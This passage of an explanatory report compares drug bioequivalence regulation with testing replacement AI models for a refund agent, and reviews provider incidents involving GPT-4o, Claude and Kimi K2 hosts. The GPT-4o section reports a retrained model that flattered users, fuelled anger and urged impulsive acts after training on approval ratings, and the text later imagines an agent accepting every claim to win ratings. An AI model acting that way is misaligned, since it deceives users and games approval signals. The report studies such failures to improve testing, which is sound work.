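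The FDA (2023) reports that it then funded several studies, which raised doubts about Accord's capsules, and later one more by BioPharma Services USA. The results indicated that the capsules may produce a higher peak level than Prograf, the brand. On 18 September 2023, the FDA changed their rating from AB, which lets pharmacists substitute them for Prograf automatically, to BX, which means the data are insufficient to show the same effect. Doctors can still prescribe them. Pink Sheet's *FDA Change In Bioequivalence Requirements Leads To Downgrade Of Accord's Generic Tacrolimus* adds that the FDA found no problems with five other tacrolimus generics.

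The FDA also simulated a patient who switches from Accord's capsules to Prograf. The trough, the blood level just before the next dose, fell by about 5%, and total exposure by about 9%. Doctors adjust tacrolimus to a target trough, so a patient on Accord's capsules could have normal trough results while the peaks were too high.

Nobody has shown that the capsules harmed patients. In its *Questions and Answers Regarding Tacrolimus Oral Capsules (Generic of Prograf)*, the FDA says it knows of no increase in side effects. This is only mildly reassuring, because transplant patients have kidney trouble for many reasons and a doctor would struggle to trace one case to a capsule's peak level. The FDA ended automatic substitution once the evidence for equivalence looked inadequate, without waiting for injuries.

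The scaled limits might not have stopped the capsules in 2011, because tacrolimus varies by about 21.9%, which is enough to widen the limits to the ordinary 80–125%. For this drug, the FDA's newer method mainly adds more precise estimates and the comparison of variability. The EMA's limits probably would have stopped the capsules. If the simulation is right, they deliver about 10% more tacrolimus than Prograf, which leaves almost no room for a confidence interval below the EMA's upper limit of 111.11%.

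### EQUIGEN and the fear of generic epilepsy drugs

Patients and doctors have feared similar harm from generic epilepsy drugs. Atif, Azeem and Sarwar (2016), in *Potential problems and recommendations regarding substitution of generic antiepileptic drugs*, reviewed 68 articles and listed more frequent seizures as one possible result of switching. Critics quoted in *Understanding patients' perspective in the use of generic antiepileptic drugs* object that bioequivalence studies test single doses in a few healthy young men, while many people with epilepsy are children or elderly.

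Liu and colleagues describe an EQUIGEN study in which 49 people with epilepsy took brand-name lamotrigine and two generics in a replicate design. All comparisons among the three products, including the one between the two generics, met the ordinary limits and a scaled version. They also met the criterion for individual bioequivalence, which takes each product's variability into account. The researchers detected no sign that products that matched on average differed for particular patients.

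This study is good evidence against the critics' claim that results from healthy volunteers don't apply to patients. It is weaker evidence about seizures, because it compared blood levels and 49 patients are too few to reveal a rare harm. It doesn't contradict the FDA's decision on Accord, since lamotrigine has a much wider safe range than tacrolimus.

Some of the harm patients reported may have had other causes. *Nocebo in Biosimilars and Generics in Neurology*, a review of cases where expecting harm may itself produce symptoms, describes a double-blind phenytoin study from 1992. Three of the 13 patients dropped out because they had more seizures, which changes in their blood levels could not explain. One was taking the generic, one the brand, and one had the problem on both. If they had known which product they were on, some might well have blamed the generic.

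Jiang cites a study of 33,645 people aged 65 or over who started warfarin, in which strokes and other clots, major bleeding and deaths did not differ between brand and generic. But these patients were starting treatment, and a model swap is more like switching products for a patient whose treatment already works. Pharmacists seem to treat the two situations differently. In a survey of 710 pharmacists, 82% said they almost always substituted a generic narrow therapeutic index drug on a first prescription, but only 60% said they did so on refills.

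### Setting an agent's margins by the harm

The FDA's classification suggests that a company should set the margin for each of an agent's behaviours according to the harm a deviation would do. Few customers will mind if the refund agent's replies get 5% longer. But if it sends one more refund in every thousand to the wrong account, six more of its 6,000 monthly refunds will go to strangers. The payment error needs a far tighter margin, even though the change is much smaller.

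The distance between normal operation and harm also matters, as it does with lamotrigine. A company can increase that distance through the harness and the permissions. If the payment system can only return money to the card the customer used, a model that sometimes gets an account number wrong can no longer send the refund to a stranger. The behaviour may then not need a tight limit, and restricting the payment system could be cheaper than testing thousands of extra cases.

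The FDA's scaling is harder to justify for agents than for drugs. Under a scaled limit, the replacement for an erratic incumbent would get a wider margin. A brand-name drug's clinical trials at least showed that patients did well despite the drug's variation. An incumbent model has rarely been through anything comparable, so its erratic behaviour may be a fault that nobody has noticed. A fixed margin like the EMA's is safer for tight-limit behaviours, though it requires more test cases. The company could still use the incumbent's variation to tighten a margin, but not to widen it.

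### Testing consistency separately

Comparing averages can miss a loss of consistency in an agent, just as it can in a drug. Suppose the shop runs each model twice on the same 500 requests, which corresponds to the four-period crossover. Both models approve 60% of the requests in every run, but the incumbent changes its decision between runs on 10 requests and the candidate on 60. Chance therefore affects the outcome of about 12% of requests with the candidate, compared with 2% with the incumbent. At 10,000 requests a month, about 1,200 customers instead of 200 might have received a different answer if they had asked again.

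The shop therefore needs a separate limit on how much less consistent the candidate may be. Like the FDA's comparison of variability, this limit can be one-sided, because greater consistency does no harm by itself. The figure of 2.5 should not carry over, because it allows for studies with a few dozen volunteers. An agent's operator can easily repeat runs and measure consistency much more precisely, so the limit can be stricter.

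The company should compare averages as well as consistency, because a model that refused every refund would be perfectly consistent. It should also score the two separately. According to Liu and colleagues, a weakness of individual bioequivalence, which the FDA does not currently use in its assessments, is that a difference in averages and a difference in variability can offset each other in a single statistic. With a merged score, a candidate that wrongly refused more refunds could still pass because it refused them more consistently.

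## Harms found after approval: bupropion and epoetin

The FDA downgraded Accord's tacrolimus before anyone had shown that it harmed patients. The agency acted much more slowly on Budeprion XL 300 mg, a generic antidepressant that patients began to complain about within months of its approval. Eprex, a drug for anaemia, caused more serious harm than Budeprion after its maker changed an inactive ingredient.

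### Budeprion: approved on tests of a smaller tablet

Budeprion XL, made by Impax Laboratories and sold by Teva, was a generic version of Wellbutrin XL, a once-daily tablet that slowly releases the antidepressant bupropion. The FDA approved the 300 mg tablet in December 2006 based on a comparison of the two brands' 150 mg tablets. Nobody had compared the 300 mg tablets in people. The FDA's *Review of Therapeutic Equivalence*, published in April 2008, explains that bupropion can cause seizures at higher doses and that the FDA did not expect the result to differ at 300 mg. The agency called relying on the lower-strength comparison "waiving up", according to Gaffney (2013), in *Now-Withdrawn Antidepressant's Bioequivalency Problems Raises Unanswered Issues, FDA Says*.

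These were the results for the 150 mg tablets, as a percentage of the brand's level, with 90% confidence intervals:

| | Fasting | After a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Total exposure (AUC) | 98% (91.9–104.4%) | 108% (101.4–115.4%) |
| Peak level (Cmax) | 89% (80.3–98.2%) | 110% (103.2–118.0%) |

All four intervals lie within 80–125%, but the lower end of the fasting peak's interval is only 0.3 percentage points above the limit. The generic also reached its peak level after two to three hours, compared with five to six for the brand. The rules set no limit on the time to peak, and the FDA did not consider the difference clinically significant.

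The brand slowed the release of bupropion with a membrane, while the generic used a matrix, a material that holds the drug and lets it out gradually, according to The Medical Letter's *Budeprion XL 300 Has Been Withdrawn* (2012). When the testing company ConsumerLab.com compared the two in a laboratory in 2007, the generic released 34% of its bupropion within two hours and the brand released 8%, according to the company's *Five Years After ConsumerLab.com Reported a Problem* (2012).

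Between January and June 2007, the FDA received 85 reports from patients who had switched from Wellbutrin XL 300 mg to Budeprion and felt worse. In 78 of the reports, the antidepressant had become less effective. The FDA re-examined the 150 mg results and concluded in 2008 that the products were equivalent.

It also asked Impax and Teva to test the 300 mg tablet and to include patients who had complained. The companies started a study but abandoned it in late 2011, saying they could not recruit enough of these patients. ConsumerLab.com, which had warned the public about Budeprion for years, says that it offered to help find them and that neither the FDA nor Teva accepted.

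In 2010, the FDA decided to sponsor its own study. The FDA's *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg Bioequivalence Studies* (2013) reports that 24 healthy adults took part and that the results arrived in August 2012, five years and eight months after the approval. Budeprion failed on both the rate and the extent of absorption. Its peak level was only 75% of the brand's, according to ConsumerLab.com. That is below the 80% limit even before allowing for chance, so Budeprion would probably have failed a larger study too.

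The FDA changed Budeprion's rating from AB to BX, as it later did with Accord's tacrolimus, and asked Impax to withdraw Budeprion. The approval formally ended on 18 March 2013, according to the FDA's *Impax Laboratories, Inc.; Withdrawal of Approval of Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release Tablets* (2013).

### Why the extrapolation failed

Extrapolating from one strength to another is often reasonable. Under USP, the US book of drug standards, lower strengths of a slow-release product may not need a human study if all strengths use the same release mechanism, contain their ingredients in the same proportions and dissolve similarly. These conditions make it likely that one company's small tablet behaves like its large one. They are much weaker evidence that two companies' products, with different release mechanisms, stay alike when the dose doubles. With Budeprion, the FDA also extrapolated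 upwards, from a dose it considered safe to test to one it considered riskier.

Researchers have not found a convincing reason for the failure at 300 mg. Gaffney reports that the FDA suspected the cause was the generic's earlier release, which might change how the gut eliminates bupropion. In *Pharmacokinetics and pharmacogenomics of bupropion in three different formulations*, Connarn, Flowers and colleagues (2017) tested one version of this idea by giving volunteers fast-, slow- and very-slow-release tablets. The ratio of breakdown products to bupropion was the same for all three, so they concluded that the gut's capacity to break down the drug was unlikely to explain the failure.

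Because the cause was unknown, the FDA could not tell from the tablets' design which other generics had the same problem. It had approved four more based on 150 mg studies. Three FDA officials, Woodcock, Khan and Yu, announced in *Withdrawal of Generic Budeprion for Nonbioequivalence* (2012) that the agency was changing its recommendations and had asked the other makers for new studies. In April 2013, the FDA still thought that the problem might be limited to Impax's formulation. By October, three of the four products had passed at 300 mg, but Watson's had failed, and Watson agreed to withdraw it. A year earlier, The Medical Letter had reported that the other 300 mg generics had not been associated with complaints.

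### What patients' reports can and can't tell a regulator

Regulators learn about many harms of marketed drugs through spontaneous reports, which patients, doctors and pharmacists send unprompted to the regulator or the manufacturer when they suspect a drug did harm. In the United States, manufacturers must forward the reports they receive to the regulator, within 15 days if the reaction is serious and missing from the label. Reviewers then look for reactions reported unusually often with one product.

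The FDA had to decide whether 78 reports of depression returning on Budeprion were unusual. It pointed out that depression often returns during treatment that has been working. In trials of two antidepressants, about 5–8% of patients relapsed within four weeks, so if 10,000 people switch to an equally good generic in a month, 500 to 800 will get worse anyway. The FDA called this "a fully satisfactory explanation" for the reports.

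The FDA's arithmetic was sound, but it showed only that an equivalent drug could have produced the reports. A considerably worse drug could have produced them too. Sales data suggested that hundreds of thousands of patients had switched. If the number was 200,000, between 10,000 and 16,000 of them would have relapsed in the first month on either product, and a generic that raised the monthly rate by one percentage point would have added 2,000 more. Nobody could have detected those additional relapses from 78 reports. The reports justified a direct test of the 300 mg tablet, but in 2008 the FDA treated its calculation almost as a substitute for one.

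The same numbers show how few people report. If 10,000 patients relapsed after switching, 78 reports are fewer than 1% of them. The FDA also had no reliable count of the people at risk. It knew that Teva's product made up about 40% of roughly a million monthly prescriptions for slow-release bupropion, but not how many of the patients taking it had switched and how many were new to the drug.

As with the generic epilepsy drugs, expectations can distort the reports, because patients usually know when they get a different tablet. In *Bioequivalence and Therapeutic Equivalence of Generic and Brand Bupropion in Adults*, Kharasch, Neiner and colleagues (2019) prevented this by hiding the tablets inside capsules and not telling patients when they switched. They gave 70 people in stable remission Wellbutrin XL 300 mg and three generics for six weeks each. Blood levels, symptoms, side effects and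 patients' opinions did not differ between the products. This is fairly good evidence that those three generics work as well as the brand. It can't settle whether Budeprion harmed anyone, since it had left the market years earlier.

When blinding is impractical, researchers can study a switch that changes only the packaging. Fife, Cepeda and colleagues (2018) studied such a switch in *Medication changes after switching from CONCERTA® brand methylphenidate HCl*. One generic of Concerta was the brand's own tablet in different external packaging. If patients who switch to it go back to the brand or start other drugs as often as patients who switch to a true generic, the tablet's formulation is probably not causing those changes.

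Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug centre, later acknowledged that the agency's conservative approach had not led to "the right conclusion" in time, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Generics Research Forges Ahead After Agency’s Bupropion Mea Culpa*. The study that settled the matter needed only 24 healthy volunteers taking single doses, which the FDA had earlier thought too risky at 300 mg.

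### Eprex: a new stabiliser

Epoetin is a manufactured version of erythropoietin, the hormone that prompts bone marrow to make red blood cells. Many people with kidney disease produce too little of it and become anaemic. Eprex, Johnson & Johnson's brand of epoetin alfa, came into use in Europe in 1988. It contained albumin, a protein from human blood, to keep the epoetin stable. *Anti-Erythropoietin Antibody Associated Pure Red Cell Aplasia Resolved after Liver Transplantation* recounts that the maker replaced the albumin with polysorbate 80 and glycine because of fears that albumin could transmit Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. The change came in 1998, and the active ingredient was supposed to stay the same.

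Some patients then developed antibodies against epoetin. These caused pure red cell aplasia, a condition in which the bone marrow almost stops making red blood cells, and left the patients with worse anaemia than the drug was meant to treat. *Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)* explains that the antibodies also neutralise the body's own erythropoietin, so patients come to depend on blood transfusions.

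Doctors had reported only three cases linked to epoetin in the first few years after its introduction, according to *Pure red cell aplasia and anti-erythropoietin antibodies in patients on hemodialysis*. In *Pure Red-Cell Aplasia and Epoetin Therapy*, Bennett, Luminari and colleagues (2004) counted 175 cases on Eprex between January 1998 and April 2004, compared with 11 on NeoRecormon and 5 on Epogen, two other brands. *Three-year safety observation of subcutaneous administration of epoetin-zeta* gives rates for kidney patients between 1998 and 2003. Eprex had 0.2 to 4.5 cases for every 10,000 patients treated for a year, and Epogen, which is also epoetin alfa, had 0.06 to 0.2.

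Almost all the patients had injected the drug under the skin. In 2002, about four years after the stabiliser changed, European authorities told doctors to stop giving Eprex to kidney patients this way. The maker later coated the rubber stoppers in its syringes, and the condition became rare again.

*Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents in the Management of Anemia in Chronic Kidney Disease* describes the two main explanations as possibilities. Polysorbate 80 may have drawn substances out of the uncoated rubber stoppers, and these may have provoked the immune system into attacking the epoetin. Alternatively, the new formulation may have been less stable, especially in heat, so that epoetin molecules clumped together and the immune system treated them as foreign. The first explanation is more troubling for anyone who replaces one part of a system, because the two materials might each have been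 harmless without the other.

An ordinary comparison of blood levels before the change would almost certainly have missed the problem, because it would have involved too few people for too short a time and would not have measured antibodies. Spontaneous reporting eventually revealed it, probably because the condition is so rare that a handful of cases stands out. Such reporting is much worse at revealing an increase in a common event, such as a relapse of depression.

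### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose that a harm occurs with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A study of 24 volunteers in which nobody has a particular reaction is compatible with a true rate of about 12%. At Eprex's worst rate, researchers would have had to follow about 6,500 patients for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

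For the refund agent, which handles 10,000 requests a month, the rule gives these figures:

| Test episodes without the harm | 95% upper bound on its rate | Harmful episodes a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, the shop therefore needs 3,000 episodes without the harm. If the harm occurs once during the test, the upper bound on its rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the shop needs about 4,700 episodes to rule out the same rate.

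Showing that a rare harm has become more common takes even more data. If the incumbent sends 1 refund in 1,000 to the wrong account and the candidate sends 2, the shop needs about 23,500 separate episodes on each model for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. For a harm this rare, checking the candidate against an absolute ceiling takes less data than comparing the two models.

The rule also assumes that the test episodes resemble real ones. If the shop reaches 3,000 episodes by running 100 requests 30 times each, it learns a lot about those requests but little about others. An episode also counts as clean only if somebody checked for the harm, and a laboratory that measured only epoetin levels would have missed the harm from Eprex even after testing a million doses.

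### Matching the evidence to the size of the change

Since nobody can run a large trial for every small change, drug regulators ask for more evidence when a change is more likely to matter. The FDA's SUPAC guidances, short for "scale-up and postapproval changes", sort a maker's changes to its own approved product into three levels. The guidance for ordinary tablets dates from 1995, and one for slow-release products followed in 1997. For ordinary tablets, the levels work roughly like this:

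| Level | Expected effect on quality and performance | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlikely to be detectable | Filler changes by up to 5% of the tablet's weight | Routine quality tests and stability data |
| 2 | Could be significant | Filler changes by 5–10% | Also laboratory comparisons of how the tablets dissolve |
| 3 | Likely to be significant | Pressing dry powder into tablets instead of first binding it into granules with liquid | Also a bioequivalence study in people, unless a proven laboratory test can replace it |

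The FDA treats any ingredient change beyond level 1 as level 3 if the drug has a narrow safe range. The evidence a maker needs therefore depends on both the size of the change and the harm it could do.

Biological products such as epoetin have a separate guideline for when a manufacturer changes how it makes its own product. This guideline, ICH's Q5E, was adopted in 2004, six years after the change to Eprex. The manufacturer first compares properties such as the structure, biological activity and stability of the old and new versions in the laboratory. The versions don't have to be identical, but they must be highly similar, and existing knowledge must be good enough to predict that the remaining differences won't make the product less safe or effective. If that knowledge isn't good enough, the manufacturer may need animal or human studies, which can include tests for immune reactions and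 monitoring after the change.

The requirement about existing knowledge is the most useful part for a model swap and the hardest to meet. An epoetin manufacturer knows a lot about which chemical differences matter, but it still may not foresee a reaction with a rubber stopper. A company that runs an agent usually knows far less about the models it is comparing, and often can't examine their weights.

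A company could still draw up its own levels for model swaps. Moving the same weights to different servers might be level 1, a compressed build level 2, and a new version or another vendor's model level 3. But Eprex shows the risk of relying on the apparent size of a change, since replacing a stabiliser looked minor compared with changing the epoetin itself. The levels should set only the minimum testing. As with narrow therapeutic index drugs, tight-limit behaviours should get the full set of tests for any change above level 1, and at least a short check for level 1 changes.

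### The same failures in a refund agent

A company repeats the Budeprion mistake if it tests a candidate in an easier setting than the one where it will work. Suppose the shop tests both models on simple refunds that take three steps. If the incumbent gets each step right 99% of the time and the candidate 98%, as in the first 20-step example, the incumbent completes 97.0% of the refunds correctly and the candidate 94.1%. That difference is within the shop's 3-point margin, but it grows to 15 points on disputes that take 20 steps, which the shop would have found only by testing long episodes.

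The reason for skipping the harder test may also be similar. The FDA accepted results from 150 mg because 300 mg seemed risky for volunteers, and a company may leave out large payments because a mistake with real money would be expensive. But a difference between the models would do the most damage in those cases. The shop can test refunds up to the $200 limit without risking real money by connecting both models to a simulated payment system.

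The equivalent of Eprex would be a change in something the shop never thought to measure. Suppose the candidate decides refunds just as well as the incumbent but copies more of each customer's message into the order notes, which the shop's warehouse software prints on return labels. The incumbent wrote only "refund approved", so nobody worried about the printing. After the swap, some labels carry phone numbers or details of an illness. The candidate could pass a test of its refund decisions on any number of cases, because the harm comes from printing its notes on the labels.

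The shop would have a better chance of catching this if it compared everything the two models write to their tools, including fields that have no margin, and had someone read a sample of the differences. It would need to monitor for any remaining harms after the swap. It is better placed to do this than the FDA was with Budeprion, because its logs record exactly how many episodes ran on each model. Complaints will still be skewed, since a customer who receives too much money is unlikely to write in.

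Being able to switch back also helps. More than half of the patients who returned to Wellbutrin XL told the FDA they felt better, but this was weak evidence because they knew which drug they were taking. The shop could switch some customers back to the old model without telling them, but only if the provider has not retired it.

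## Provider-side changes: GPT-4o, Claude and the hosts of Kimi K2

The refund shop can compare two models before swapping them itself, but it may learn of a provider's change only from its customers. A provider can retrain a model and keep its name, or change only the servers and software that run it. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the same model may also behave differently from one hosting company to the next. The problem goes back at least to 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that the March and June versions of GPT-4 differed widely on the same questions.

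### GPT-4o: an update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a retrained GPT-4o to ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The cause was probably a change in training. OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

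Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have done harm, as Eprex's stabiliser and rubber stoppers may have. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It published no results from removing the changes one at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

OpenAI's offline tests of the combined model before launch, which covered skills such as maths and coding as well as personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had already discussed that risk, and the company's published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy,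 but the launch process included no test for it. OpenAI launched the model on the strength of the offline and A/B results, despite the testers' unease.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because one of its measures was the thumbs ratings, which the training had just rewarded. A model trained to earn more approval will probably earn more approval, whatever else has changed. Testing more users would only have measured that approval more precisely. The refund shop would have the same problem if it judged a candidate by customer ratings. A model that accepted every customer's claim would get very good ratings, and the shop would notice the problem only when it added up the refunds.

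By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. The FDA took more than five years to act on Budeprion, but OpenAI had the advantages of hundreds of millions of users and an old version that was still available.

OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to stopping launches over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, on the basis of testers' judgement, even when A/B results look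 good. It planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

OpenAI's promise to announce even subtle updates may be the most useful one for companies that build on its models, because without an announcement they don't know when to repeat their tests. OpenAI had not announced the GPT-4o update beforehand because it expected the effect to be small. OpenAI did not say how large an increase in sycophancy would stop a launch, so its new sycophancy test still needs a margin.

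### Claude in 2025: the same weights on faulty servers

Anthropic's problem in August and September 2025 did not involve retraining. It runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and claims to hold all three to "strict equivalence standards", according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Three faults then broke that equivalence, and Anthropic's tests missed them. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives the details:

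| Fault | Models and dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix on 4 September, fully rolled out by 18 September | Worse answers for 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| Wrong settings on servers with Google chips | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code |
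| A compiler bug in the software that picks the next word | Haiku 3.5, late August to early September; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | The most likely next word sometimes dropped out of consideration |

The third fault was a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, usually a word or part of one, and the serving software picks from the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic's software found these with an approximate method, and the bug made that method return wrong results in some configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug. Anthropic removed the workaround on 26 August, believing it had fixed the underlying problem. The fault then came and went depending on unrelated details, such as whether an engineer had debugging tools switched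 on.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because, in the company's words, "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a routine load-balancing change made that day, which had sent more requests to the wrong servers.

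The routing fault could have only a small effect on an average score. Suppose a misrouted request is ten percentage points more likely to produce a wrong answer. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls by 0.08 points. If 16% are misrouted, it falls by 1.6 points, which is still within the refund shop's 3-point margin.

The average also doesn't show how the harm was distributed. After one request went to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too. If 16% of requests were misrouted at random, 97% of 20-step episodes would contain at least one. With this "sticky" routing, closer to 16% of episodes would be affected, but most steps in those episodes would go wrong more often. Anthropic found that about 30% of people using Claude Code, its coding agent, had at least one message sent to a wrong server during the incident. The shop should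 therefore check how many episodes go badly wrong as well as the average.

The effects also varied by platform. The routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's cloud. The other two faults did not affect either platform. A company that compares two Claude models through Anthropic's own interface and then runs the winner on Bedrock has tested a slightly different service from the one its customers will use.

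Anthropic thanks users in its official incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that helped it find the faults. It has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the servers customers use. It also began checking for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who noticed an apparent lack of unit tests (automatic checks of single pieces of code) and thought Anthropic was relying too much on evaluating whole answers. His criticism is fair for the compiler bug, because comparing the approximate method with the exact one could have revealed a missing word without anyone judging an answer. But a unit test of that method would not have caught the routing fault.

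Anthropic's experience is a good reason to keep the short check of tight-limit behaviours even for a level 1 change, such as moving the same weights to different servers.

### Claude Code in 2026: a change to the harness

Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026, when users complained that Claude Code had become worse. This time the servers were working properly, and customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API saw no change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

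On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and it considered that a good trade. Users disagreed, so Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic had measured the right thing but misjudged how large a loss in quality its customers would accept.

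The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept editing files and calling tools with less and less record of why it had started, and users noticed it repeating itself and choosing odd tools. Anthropic had not caught the bug in code reviews, automated tests or use by its own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for a while, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

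The third change is especially relevant to model swaps. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor, so before its release Anthropic told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing found no decline. The instruction took effect with the new model's release on 16 April and also applied to older models. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. An adjustment for a candidate can therefore also harm the incumbent, and a company that tests both models only with the new instructions would see no difference between them.

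Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full and rejected suggestions that it had not been open with users. It had explained the lower default in the product at the time, but the full account came seven weeks after the first change. Until then, a company relying on Claude Code would have had to find the deletion bug itself. Anthropic now tests every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model separately and limits model-specific instructions to the model they are meant for. It also plans to gradually release any change that might make the agent less capable.

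### Kimi K2: one model, many hosts

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, so dozens of companies could in principle offer the same model. Customers tend to choose among them by price and speed. After complaints that K2 handled tools badly on some services, Moonshot built the *K2 Vendor Verifier* to compare other hosts with its own service. The test sends each host the same 4,000 requests and takes two measurements.

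The first is whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as the official service. If TP is the number of requests on which both call a tool, FP the number on which only the host does, and FN the number on which only the official service does, the score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A score of 100% means they call tools in exactly the same cases. The second measurement, schema accuracy, is the share of the host's tool calls that have the required format.

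Moonshot also ran its official service several times to see how much the F1 score varies by chance. For K2-0905, the average was 84% and the lowest score 82.71%, so Moonshot accepts a host that scores above 80%. K2 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before it answers, averaged only 76%, and its threshold is 73%. The verifier has no threshold for schema accuracy. These are some of the results for K2-0905 from 15 November 2025:

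| Service | F1 | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 100% |
| Together | At least 80% | 71.96% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 84.47% |

Moonshot tested 14 hosts and serving programs. Only two fell below the threshold for F1, which measures whether the model calls tools at the right time, but six had a schema accuracy (the share of tool calls in the right format) of 76% or less. Groq's tool calls were always in the right format but often came at the wrong time, while Together's usually came at the right time but were often in the wrong format. A single combined score could have hidden both problems.

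The official service called a tool on 1,274 of the 4,000 requests. If two runs each make that many calls, an F1 of 84% means they disagree about whether to call a tool on about 410 requests, or 10%. At the 80% threshold, the disagreement rate is about 13%. For K2 Thinking, the rate is 24% for the official service and 26% at the threshold. Because two runs of the official service disagree this often, a comparison based on one run per host would be hard to interpret without this baseline.

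Moonshot is right to measure this variation, but its thresholds reflect what is normal for the model rather than what is safe for a customer. K2 Thinking gets a looser limit because it is less consistent. The FDA similarly widens its limits for highly variable drugs, but Moonshot has no equivalent of the clinical trials that justify doing so. The low end of the scale is also misleading, because a host that called a tool on every request would still score about 66% for K2 Thinking, only seven points below the threshold. One host, Chutes, came close to this, calling a tool on 3,657 requests, compared with 1,958 on the official service, and scored 68.10%.

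Neither measurement checks whether the call is correct. If the refund agent called the payment tool at the right moment and in the right format, but for $180 instead of $18, it would pass both. The shop would also have to compare the amounts and recipients.

Differences between hosts often come from the software around the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run K2-0905 with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The first run produced 218 valid tool calls, while the official service produced 1,286 on the same test. vLLM was leaving out the marker for the start of the model's reply, so the model often continued the user's text instead. It also turned empty messages into bits of code that disrupted the model's output, and it rejected some good calls because their labels had a slightly unusual format.

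After repairs, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. Most of the remaining errors occurred when the model tried to call a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Moonshot's official service blocks such calls with a component that vLLM lacked at the time. The official service's perfect format score therefore depends partly on software that does not come with the downloadable weights.

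Moonshot later expanded the verifier. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, the company reports that wrong sampling settings caused many of the odd results users had seen, but that differences between hosts remained widespread. The new version first checks the settings. It then tests image processing, tool calls, a full coding task and long answers, which can reveal compression damage that short tests miss. A complete run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot plans a public leaderboard and gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before customers use them.

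### Audits for undisclosed substitution

Moonshot's verifier works best with hosts that want to serve K2 correctly. A dishonest host could serve a cheaper model under K2's name, or recognise the test requests, half of which are public, and treat them specially. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier audits which suggest that substitution happens. Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models produced different text from the reference model. A team led by Zhang checked 24 reseller endpoints and could not confirm the advertised model at 45.8% of them. One had replaced GPT-5 with GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model.

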